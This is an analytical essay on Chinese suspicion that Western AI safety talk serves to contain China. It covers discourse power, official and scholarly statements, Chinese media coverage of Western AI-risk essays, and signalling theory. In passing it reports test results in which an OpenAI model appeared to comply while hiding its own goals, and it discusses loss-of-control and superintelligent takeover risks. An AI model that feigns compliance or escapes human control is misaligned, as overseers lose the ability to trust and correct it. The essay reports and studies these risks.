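# Western aims to write global AI rules and Chinese suspicion of AI safety

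## What "discourse power" means and what the suspicion claims

American and Chinese officials disagree in public about who should write the rules for artificial intelligence (AI). "We can't let China write the rules around AI," the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a conference in Washington in July 2021 (Fromer and Xu Klein, *US and allies must set 'democratic' rules for artificial intelligence*, 2021). On 18 July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, accused "certain developed countries" of seeking "technological hegemony", building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology "under different pretexts", according to the UN Security Council's verbatim record. His successor, Fu Cong, spoke more directly about who should write the rules in December 2024. China Daily (2024) reported that he objected to imposing rules on others and said a small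 number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI.

Many Chinese officials and commentators go further and treat Western talk of AI safety as one pretext for defining the rules, keeping China out of negotiations and slowing its technology. This view can be called the containment reading. Containment, a term made famous by American policy towards the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, means holding back a rival's power, in this case China's AI capability or influence. The containment reading draws much of its force from a Chinese political concept, *huayuquan*, usually translated as "discourse power".

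### Discourse power

Discourse power is the ability to set the concepts, agenda and norms that others use. In the Chinese term, *huayuquan*, *huayu* means speech or discourse, but *quan* can be short for either of two words that sound alike, one meaning "right" and the other "power". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), an entry in a Stanford project's guide to Chinese technology policy, therefore gives both "discourse power" and "the right to speak". Zhang Zhizhou, a professor in Beijing, argued in 2017 that China already had the right to express itself internationally but needed the power. Murphy, in *Huayuquan 话语权*, uses the term to include the ability to set the limits of acceptable debate, which is the sense that matters most for AI.

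Chinese scholars took much of the idea of discourse power from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how expert knowledge and social control support each other. When doctors decide what counts as madness, for example, they also help decide whom an asylum may confine. In *China's Rise and Its Discursive Power Strategy*, the Tsinghua University scholar Zhao (2016) applies this idea to relations between states and divides discursive power into three elements. The first is "power facts", meaning enough real strength to maintain or overturn an order. The second, which Zhao places at the core, is a set of rules that different groups share. The third is social practice, through which the strength and the rules come to support each other. On this account, a country with a large economy but no part in shaping the shared rules would have the first element but little discursive power.

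Denisov (2020), in *The Concept of "Discursive Power" and the Transformation of Chinese Foreign Policy*, finds that Chinese theorists substantially changed Foucault's ideas when they adapted them. One difference is that Foucault thought of power as diffused through a society, with no single owner, while Chinese policy writers treat it as an asset that a state can lack, acquire and lose.

That version is closer to the thinking of the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci, who argued that a ruling class governs by consent as well as by force, because other people come to accept its outlook as common sense. Gramsci called this hegemony, and Chinese complaints about Western "discourse hegemony" closely resemble his argument. The party also has its own tradition of this thinking, through Lenin and Mao. Center for Strategic Translation's *Discursive Power* explains that Mao denied that a neutral public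 sphere existed and held that every idea belonged to the class interest or political programme of whoever put it forward.

The phrase entered politics slowly. In *Discourse Power*, Chen found it in a 2000 *People's Daily* commentary about the weak position of Asian art beside Western art, and in a 2003 news report about carmakers that needed their own research to have a say in their industry. In 2008, when China faced foreign criticism after unrest in Tibet, officials began to blame the country's weak discourse power. DigiChina's earliest example from a government document comes from a 2011 party plenum. Xi Jinping has used the term repeatedly since 2013, and in May 2021 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China's discourse power should match its national strength.

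The grievance behind this is that China's influence lags behind its wealth. Thibaut (2022), in *Chinese Discourse Power*, writes that China sees itself as a "rule taker" in an order that the United States built around its own values and interests. As a remedy, Chinese scholars propose that a country needs both the "power to speak", which means putting forward a vision of world order, and the "power to be heard", which means getting foreign audiences to accept that vision and build it into norms, rules and standards.

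Discourse power (*huayuquan*) resembles soft power, the American political scientist Joseph Nye's term for getting others to want what you want through attraction. CCP Watch (2018) accepts "soft power with Chinese characteristics" as a rough first description but treats *huayuquan* as a distinct feature of Chinese foreign policy. Chinese sources disagree on whether it is a form of soft power. A 2021 *People's Daily* article classed it as one, but Zhao lists equating the two among five common mistakes, because admiration for a country's culture does not by itself give that country influence over international affairs. A foreigner drawn to Chinese films by soft power may still judge China by American ideas of human rights, which discourse power would explain.

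### Rule-setting power and three kinds of rules

Rule-setting power is the narrower ability to decide the content of international standards, principles or laws. Discourse power also covers the earlier decisions about which problems need rules and what to call them. A campaign group may put a danger on every government's agenda but have no vote on the treaty that follows, while an engineer may draft an important specification that no politician discusses. Chinese officials often treat the two kinds of power as the same. In 2016 Wang Xiujun, then deputy head of China's internet regulator, said, "Whoever sets standards has discourse power."

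Chinese writers use the term "institutional discourse power" (*zhiduxing huayuquan*) for the influence a state holds in rule-making bodies through votes, seats and the chance to draft. Chen and Wang (2016), in *全球经济治理中制度性话语权的中国策*, applied it to China's strategy in global economic governance, where a country's share of the votes at the International Monetary Fund is a simple measure of it. Wang's *Power of Discourse in Free Trade Agreement Negotiation* divides the power into the abilities to control, assimilate and contest rules. Wang argues that the United States and the European Union strengthened their control by negotiating first with weak or trade-dependent partners. The worry for a country outside such talks is that many others may have signed the text before it is consulted.

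"Rules", though, covers at least three different things, and Raimondo's sentence would fit any of them.

A technical standard is a specification, such as one for measuring a system's error rate or documenting its training data. Engineers and national delegates negotiate standards in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Standards are voluntary unless a customer or a law requires them, but a company whose product already fits one avoids the expense and delay of redesigning it.

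Political principles state the qualities governments think AI should have, such as fairness, transparency and human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative is one example. A Chinese spokesperson said in Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) that it aims to build consensus through dialogue. No court enforces such texts, but they matter because later negotiators and legislators borrow their wording. This makes them the purest case of discourse power among the three.

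Binding law carries penalties. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) compares the European Union's AI Act with China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which require companies to uphold "core socialist values". Each law applies in only one jurisdiction, but foreign companies must obey it to sell there, so it can shape products elsewhere.

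The three kinds of rule can overlap. For example, a regulator can make a voluntary standard compulsory by refusing to approve products that fail it. Even so, a government may work hard on one kind of rule and neglect another. Evidence that American delegates try to steer an ISO committee would be a weak guide to whether Washington wants a treaty, and a speech about shared values may have no effect on the standards engineers write.

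### Why the meaning of "safety" looks like a contest

People who think in terms of discourse power ask who defined a widely used political term and who benefits from it. The Center for Strategic Translation notes that Chinese discussions treat "human rights" and "universal values" as tools that legitimise American dominance rather than as sincere moral commitments. "AI safety" entered international politics largely through English-speaking researchers, companies and governments, so people who think this way would probably be suspicious of it too.

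They also have a substantive point, because the definition of safety does decide which models pass a safety test. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Chinese regulators define it in their own way. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined AI safety standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. The standards require developers to maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 main risks. Some of these risks match international practice, but violations of core socialist values come first on the list, and the sample questions treat some human-rights advocacy as a threat to state power. When the group's researcher asked three Chinese chatbots in English for Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes, two of them, from Zhipu and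 DeepSeek, gave a stock defence of government policy and named no programmes. Those answers are safe by the Chinese standard but would look like censorship to a Western tester, and a Western model that answered the question fully might fail the Chinese test.

If one of these definitions became the international one, developers on the other side would have to change their products or accept the label "unsafe". Western writers reason about China in the same way. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama read a Chinese action plan that promises AI governance in the name of safety as an attempt to design the world's AI rules.

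The method has a weakness that affects both sides. It can show that a definition benefits its author, but not what the author believes. A country that writes drug-safety rules to suit its own laboratories gains a commercial edge, and its regulators may still sincerely worry about patients being poisoned. Anyone who assumes from the start that ideas are weapons will be equally suspicious of sincere and insincere warnings, and so will learn nothing from either.

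The warnings discussed here are about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A terrorist group might misuse a model to design a pathogen. An accident might start with a faulty automated system in a power grid or a military command. Loss of control means that capable systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct them.

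This worry is much older than the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. The British mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, warned about giving a purpose to a machine that its operators could not interrupt in time. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. None of these men had a Chinese competitor to hold back, so their warnings rule out one crude version of the suspicion, that somebody invented the danger to contain China. It is still possible that somebody has since used the old fear for that purpose.

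The concern is not only Western. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, told the Security Council at the same July 2023 meeting that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. Zhang Jun, in the speech that condemned technological hegemony, asked that humanity keep the ability to press a "pause button" at critical moments.

### The five claims

Suspicion of American motives was common in Chinese scholarship before AI became a diplomatic subject, though far from universal. Thibaut cites a survey of 108 Chinese academic articles in which nearly 26 per cent of the authors held that the United States used its control of the international system to contain China. Applied to AI safety, the containment reading contains five claims:

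1. The West wants to write the rules for AI.
2. The West wants to keep China out of the making of those rules.
3. The West wants to slow the development of Chinese AI.
4. The West uses talk of AI safety to achieve these ends.
5. The West's professed fear of catastrophe is not sincere.

People who accept one of these claims tend to accept them all, but only one logical link connects them. The fourth claim describes a means, so it requires at least one of the first three, which describe ends. That link rules out only two of the 32 possible combinations of true and false claims, and the full containment reading is one of the 30 that remain.

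The first three claims are distinct. A government that wants to write the rules may want China to take part, because a rule that China never accepts will not restrain Chinese laboratories. Another may exclude China from a group for fear of espionage and have no rules to propose. A ban on selling advanced chips can slow Chinese AI without any international rule. In August 2026, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft American letter warning 35 countries in US-backed AI partnerships that they could not also join China's rival framework. *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reported a Chinese spokesperson's reply that every country had the right to choose its partners. Such a letter is evidence for the second claim but has no bearing on whether anyone in Washington fears a catastrophe.

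Either of the fourth and fifth claims could also be true without the other. A manufacturer of fire doors profits from the fear of fire but may also share it. The head of an AI company could exaggerate the dangers of a product to make it sound powerful to investors, which would be insincere but have nothing to do with China. The fifth claim also needs a more exact subject than "the West", because some Western officials, executives and researchers may be frightened while others find the fear convenient.

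The first and fifth claims matter most, because people who hold the containment reading so often infer one from the other. A state can want to write the rules and also fear catastrophe. A government that expects AI to become capable of killing millions has more reason to care who drafts the safeguards and to distrust a rival's draft. An ambition to set rules is therefore weak evidence that a state's fear is insincere.

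Real speakers combine these positions. Over one weekend in September 2026, three American technology leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, called on AI companies to slow the most advanced development, and Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would endanger US national security. On Monday, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded by warning against fear-mongering and confrontation (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). On Tuesday, a reporter asked Guo about the same appeals and about China's own assessment of the risks. Guo answered that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

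## How Chinese officials, scholars and media describe Western AI safety talk

Guo Jiakun's two answers are typical of Chinese officials, who accuse the United States of using technology policy to hold China back and also say that advanced AI is dangerous. Scholars and journalists make both points, with varying emphasis.

Surveys reveal little about how many Chinese officials and scholars see Western AI safety talk as a means of containment. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities and found that 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. But students are not policy experts, and the question was not about Western motives. Officials' and scholars' own writings, and the readers they wrote for, are better evidence.

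### The official formulas

Chinese diplomats reuse a few phrases. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI. On 2 December 2024, when the United States tightened its chip controls, China's commerce ministry accused it of overstretching the concept of national security. Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

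These phrases express the claims that the West wants to exclude China and slow it down. They are much weaker evidence of how officials see AI safety, because officials use them in almost any dispute over technology. In February 2023 a foreign ministry spokesperson made the same complaint about national security when the US government banned TikTok from official devices, a dispute that did not involve fears of human extinction.

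Chinese leaders also warn about the dangers of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, collects examples. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". In *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on that speech, Arcesati called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubted that it showed concern about alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology.

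Writers in the state press are blunter about American motives. Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) attacked the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for calling a Chinese lead in AI the "biggest risk", ahead of safety and job losses. The newspaper said such statements were meant to demonise Chinese AI and justify further efforts to contain it. It was responding to a remark about competition rather than a warning of catastrophe. In 2025, a commentator in Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* likewise attributed American alarm to fear of a more influential China.

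Some complaints are about access. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) objected to the US government's order that Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, and compared it to Cold War tactics. This case is closer to the containment reading, since the government cited national security and the order covered every foreign national. But a reader could accept that the models were dangerous and still object to restricting access by nationality.

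In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"), Zhang accused some Western countries of trying to use AI to contain others. The same article also listed loss of control over AI among the risks that China must not ignore.

### Scholars who see a contest for discourse power

Chinese specialists in international relations have applied the idea of discourse power directly to AI safety. In October 2023, a few weeks before Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank under the city government, published *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Building international rules for the development of AI"). The report (Lu Chuanying et al., 2023) said that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands were trying to monopolise the leading role in making these rules.

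As evidence against Washington, Lu and colleagues listed groups in which it coordinated AI policy with partners, including NATO, the Quad (with Japan, India and Australia) and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. As evidence against London, they cited Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, who had spoken of consolidating British and American joint leadership in future technologies. They took this as an accidental admission of the summit's real purpose. They believed that Britain wanted to host an international AI regulator in London and so gain discourse power over the rules.

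That inference is weak by the report's own standards, because Lu and colleagues go on to advise China to seek the leading role in building international rules. If wanting to lead shows that Britain's concern for safety is a cover, it shows the same about China's. They also discuss technical safety soberly, listing tests for dangerous capabilities among the measures AI needs. They cite, without questioning the signatories' sincerity, the 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

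A year later Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) issued a briefing on the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models. In the briefing, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* ("A preview of the AI safety institutes' network meeting"), Gao Longxu (2024) took the dangers seriously, discussing the possible use of models to develop biological and chemical weapons, and test results in which an OpenAI model appeared to comply with human wishes while hiding its own goals.

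Gao nevertheless expected the meeting to split the world into camps. Western governments would agree on tests and share information within a "core circle", while countries in an outer circle would face stricter checks before they could obtain technology. A common safety test would then work as a trade barrier even if everyone who designed it was worried about bioweapons. Gao also predicted "governance involution", in which governments would hold rival summits and issue symbolic declarations to compete for discourse power. "Involution" is Chinese slang for exhausting, fruitless competition. All 19 items in Gao's bibliography are in English, many of them from American think tanks, so this suspicion drew partly on Western writing.

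Ding Di of Tongji University in Shanghai offers a more careful version in *大国竞争、战略稳定与治理合作* ("Great-power competition, strategic stability and governance cooperation", 2024). Ding traced American policy from the Obama administration to Biden's and found three aims: public safety, competition with other powers and military stability. Ding argues that winning the competition and keeping technological hegemony come first, and that international safety cooperation has become an "appendage" to them. This implies that Washington will choose advantage over safety when the two conflict, a prediction that can be checked against its later conduct.

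*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), first published in China Daily, makes the broadest argument. Dong Ting, also at CISS, asks why, if scientists from every major power agree that AI threatens human survival, their governments go straight back to competing. Dong answers that defining the risk has itself become a form of competition.

The blast and radiation of a nuclear weapon can be measured, but nobody can yet prove to everyone's satisfaction whether AI's greatest risk is mass unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. Each player can therefore promote the definition of AI risk that suits it. American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" (the most advanced models) makes Silicon Valley companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics, where they have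 regulatory experience, and China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance.

Dong applies the argument to China as well as the West, which most versions of the containment reading do not. But a simpler explanation is that governments can share a fear and still compete if none of them trusts the others to stop, as the nuclear powers did for decades. Dong also says that calling risks "constructed" does not mean denying them, and still supports technical research and practical safeguards.

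Chip controls seem to have done more to spread this kind of suspicion than anything safety researchers wrote. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a 2024 commentary by Arcesati and Creemers on newly translated Chinese documents, discussed two academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, who saw AI leadership as a tool of American hegemony. Arcesati observed that such pessimistic views had become more common in China since Washington began restricting sales of advanced chips in October 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit.

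### Scholars and scientists who see a shared danger

Other prominent Chinese experts argue that a catastrophe would threaten everyone. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced how this concern grew. In 2021 Wen Gao, who has briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on systems that might improve themselves far beyond human ability. The paper predicted a catastrophe unless people developed enough countermeasures. Such worries remained marginal for a time, and China's first AI regulations dealt with online content.

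The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought concerns about AI safety into open debate. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and Western colleagues warned in a paper that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The Chinese term, *anquan*, can also mean security, but Sheehan thinks the party meant safety rather than censorship, because it listed the systems beside food safety, biosecurity and disaster relief and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere.

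Sheehan was less sure how to interpret China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised risks from advanced AI. Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international governance, and signing kept them involved, so they may have endorsed Western safety language that they only half believed.

Such warnings have since appeared in the party's own newspaper, *People's Daily*. In a July 2026 interview with the paper, translated by the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology (2026), the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan called loss of control the most concerning kind of AI risk. Xue was particularly worried about a cycle in which AI improved itself with no human engineers involved, calling it "a stage that must be avoided". Xue also saw little reason to expect more from the United States at present, and gave this as a reason for China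 to lead.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, draws a more cooperative conclusion. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, from May 2026, Xiao (2026) criticised the American language of "winning the AI race", arguing that it crowded out one of the few areas where the two countries could still work together. In September, Xiao wrote in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* that sustained dialogue was a strategic necessity because the risks of frontier models cross borders.

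Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), also want global cooperation on AI safety but reject a popular Western model for it, which treats AI like nuclear weapons and the US and China like Cold War superpowers. They argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its properties and effects, and that focusing on two countries leaves out everyone else. Chinese scholars can disagree with a Western safety proposal without suspecting the proposer's motives.

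Chinese opinion is divided on how near the danger is. Sheehan reports that at the 2024 Shanghai conference, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. The terms are also unclear. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. An official who uses the phrase may mean a rogue superintelligence, or only a system that fails to meet a regulator's requirements.

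### What Chinese readers see of Western safety writing

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines how Chinese media covered four of the best-known Western essays on AI risk, drawing on 61 sources from mainland China. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. If Chinese public debate mainly saw Western AI safety talk as a way to contain China, Chinese media would probably treat these essays as propaganda.

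All four essays forecast superintelligent AI within a few years, and all discuss the US-China rivalry:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" argues for an American Manhattan Project to keep the country's lead. Duff found 13 Chinese articles on it.
- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other from building superintelligence. It drew only six.
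- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between the two countries. It received more than 20.
- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out the main dangers of powerful AI and possible defences. It also received more than 20.

Duff estimates that coverage of each of the last two essays reached more than a million readers. Major financial and technology outlets covered all four. State-affiliated organisations showed less interest. *The Paper*, a state media outlet, picked up "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

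Duff classed 85 per cent of the 61 sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's content. Many still conveyed its warnings vividly. AI Era, a technology account with millions of followers on the messaging service WeChat, told its readers that AI's power hung over humanity like a sword of Damocles, and called Amodei "gentle and elegant". A user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front had already gone over a cliff.

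Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, usually in passing. The share was 60 per cent among sources on "AI 2027" but 18 per cent among those on Amodei's essay, although Amodei supports chip controls on China and names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published an almost complete translation of the essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the party. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities" in its version, and AI Era's timeline of "AI 2027" omitted everything about China.

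The originals remained freely available and some sources did discuss the hostile passages, so Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made most of these cuts themselves. They may have done so partly because readers were more interested in technology than in geopolitics.

The study is good evidence that Chinese technology media engage with arguments about catastrophic risk and that the state had not imposed a hostile line on these essays. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese readers reject the containment reading, since many of them never saw the passages most likely to provoke it. Editors cut material to protect the party from criticism, and in doing so removed some of the best evidence for the party's own complaint. Someone who read Amodei's missing paragraph might find his warning about AI convincing and still decide that he wanted to keep China behind.

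The study also doesn't show what officials believe. Duff suggests that writers for outlets such as AI Era may influence policymakers, which is plausible because Chinese academics and journalists do bring foreign debates into the regulatory process. But a summary on WeChat is weak evidence of what the Politburo will decide. Neutral coverage doesn't imply agreement, and Duff does not divide the other 15 per cent into supporters and critics.

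### Sincere suspicion and diplomatic argument

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers whether three leading Chinese researchers believe their own warnings by looking at the audiences they addressed. Most of the statements it collects were in Chinese, and many were made at events inside China that nobody promoted abroad, so they were unlikely to be attempts to mislead foreigners. One of the three, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI, also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

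The suspicion of the West also seems sincere. Lu, Gao and Ding wrote in Chinese, largely for people who follow or make policy, and they probably wouldn't invent a threat when briefing their own side. Lu and Ding also gave advice that makes little sense unless their suspicion is correct. Ding, for instance, wanted China to develop its own safety agenda.

Censorship limits how much public statements reveal about what Chinese experts believe. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) describes how the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who had criticised state surveillance, and suspended Lao's account. A scholar who thought Washington's intentions were good might prefer not to say so publicly. Logogram thinks experts have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not settled its position. The leadership has had no settled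 position on catastrophic risk for much of this period, but it has had one on American hostility, so Chinese warnings about AI are probably a better guide to private opinion than Chinese complaints about America.

The official formulas are weaker evidence of what Chinese officials believe, because they would be useful to China even if nobody in Beijing believed them. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the *Forum* on Xi's speech, pointed out that China's appeals to diversity and equality in AI were aimed at the many countries with no leading AI company, not at Washington. Those countries have their own reasons to fear exclusion, so when China complains about exclusive clubs, it is also inviting them to join a different one. Lu and colleagues had recommended this approach in 2023, when they urged China to represent developing countries and help them gain discourse power.

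Lu Chuanying's later work expresses both suspicion and a wish for cooperation. Quoted in East View Press' *AI for Good*, Lu called American lobbying against Chinese AI an organised smear campaign that served to promote "decoupling", the separation of the two economies. Yet in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A new stage in the US-China AI contest under Trump 2.0"), written for a Chinese academic journal, Lu and Cai (2025) found considerable room for the two governments to cooperate on AI safety, international standards and preventing the spread of intelligent weapons.

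## How to tell a wish to set rules from a fear of catastrophe

Chinese diplomats have reason to complain about exclusive clubs whether or not they believe the complaint, and the same is true of Western officials who warn of catastrophe. A minister who is terrified of engineered pandemics will give speeches about the danger, but so will one who wants other countries to adopt rules drafted at home. Observers therefore have to judge sincerity by conduct, especially conduct that an insincere minister would have avoided. Economists and political scientists studied this problem for decades before AI became a diplomatic subject, mostly in arms races and military crises.

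### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the listener cannot check it and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. Such talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has information and a receiver who lacks it but takes the action that affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and the receiver can learn more when the two sides want similar things.

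Suppose that the danger from an AI system could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that only American officials know the true figure. Chinese officials want to respond in proportion to the danger, but the Americans always want them to respond as if it were 0.1 higher. An exact report would not be credible, because the Americans would be tempted to add 0.1 and the Chinese would know it. The Americans can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The Chinese respond at the middle of the range they are told, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". When the danger is exactly 0.3, the Americans want a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so they gain nothing by lying. If they wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the Chinese could learn nothing from them.

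*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains that a sender and receiver with identical interests can tell each other everything, while talk between players with directly opposed interests conveys no information. The United States and China fall between these extremes. Both would suffer in an AI-assisted pandemic, but each would gain if the other slowed down first. A Chinese official can therefore learn something from an American warning, but should discount it more heavily when it ends with a request that China slow down.

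### Costly signals

Observers can learn more from an act if an insincere actor would lose too much by taking it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can send such a signal. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend money up front, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and he was puzzled that this logic does not hold in every real case.

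*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. A government pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, only reducible costs made a signal more credible when the amount was small. The other three kinds worked only when the cost was high.

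However, the amount a government spends can mislead observers. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a signal needs to be a burden for a dishonest sender, though not necessarily for an honest one. Observers learn little when a government spends billions on something that a dishonest government would also have bought.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI and gives examples of all four mechanisms. A government can tie its hands by publicly promising to test AI models, or sink costs by building test facilities. Regular verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres impose instalment costs. Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, is a reducible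 cost.

The three authors then studied signals about military AI, "democratic AI" and companies' releases of large language models. Democratic AI is the case closest to the dispute over who writes the rules. CSET concluded that American support for AI built around human rights and privacy strongly signals the country's values, but may alienate partners who do not share them and invite charges of hypocrisy. Even if sincere, such a signal would not show whether a government fears catastrophe, because a government can care about privacy without expecting AI to cause mass deaths.

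Governments may also find it unusually hard to send a convincing signal about advanced AI. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Putting money behind the promise might not be convincing either, because a sum that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Leaders and their aims also change, so a rival who trusts one president may not trust the next.

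Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder than showing resolve. A state can look tough by buying weapons it would be glad to have anyway, but to look harmless it usually has to make itself more vulnerable. Some sincere governments will not take that risk, so failing to take it is weaker evidence of bad faith than it first appears.

### The security dilemma and misperception

Something done only for safety can still look hostile. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem, the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the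 British intended. Similarly, an American AI laboratory that hurries because it thinks a careless rival might get there first will look to Beijing much like one that hurries in order to dominate.

A decade earlier, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis 1968) had listed common mistakes in judging other states' intentions. Decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. They also tend to overlook that evidence for their own theory may fit another theory equally well. In April 1940, for example, the British and Norwegians detected German ships on their way to invade Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic and took the ships' course as confirmation, although ships heading for either destination would at first have followed the same course.

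Jervis also advised people to be suspicious when several of their beliefs support the same conclusion but have no logical connection. In the winter of 1939, Finns who thought it would be disastrous to give the Soviet Union a military base also tended to think Moscow would back down if refused, while those who thought the concession tolerable tended to expect a refusal to lead to war. The danger of granting a base has little to do with whether Stalin was bluffing, so Jervis suspected that psychology explained part of the pattern. Accepting all five claims of the containment reading together deserves similar suspicion.

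As a safeguard, Jervis recommended deciding before events occur what would count for and against a theory.

### Six tests

Six questions follow from this work. An observer can ask them about a government, a company or an individual campaigner:

1. Does the actor accept costs itself?
2. Does it include the rival?
3. Does the rule address a catastrophic hazard, or market share and values?
4. Would the rule make sense if China had no AI industry?
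5. Does the concern persist when it is politically inconvenient?
6. Would the actor accept checks on itself?

A government that delays its own companies' models gives up revenue and perhaps part of a technical lead. A government that used safety only as a means to other ends would rather keep both. But the sacrifice may bring other benefits. Large companies, for example, sometimes welcome expensive licensing because smaller competitors cannot afford it. The security dilemma may also keep a frightened government from slowing down.

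Observers may also disagree about whom a restriction harms. The US order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, for example, hurt an American company and drew attention to dangerous capabilities. Yet Stanford REAP, a research programme, found that the main reaction abroad was concern that Washington held a "kill switch" over AI models.

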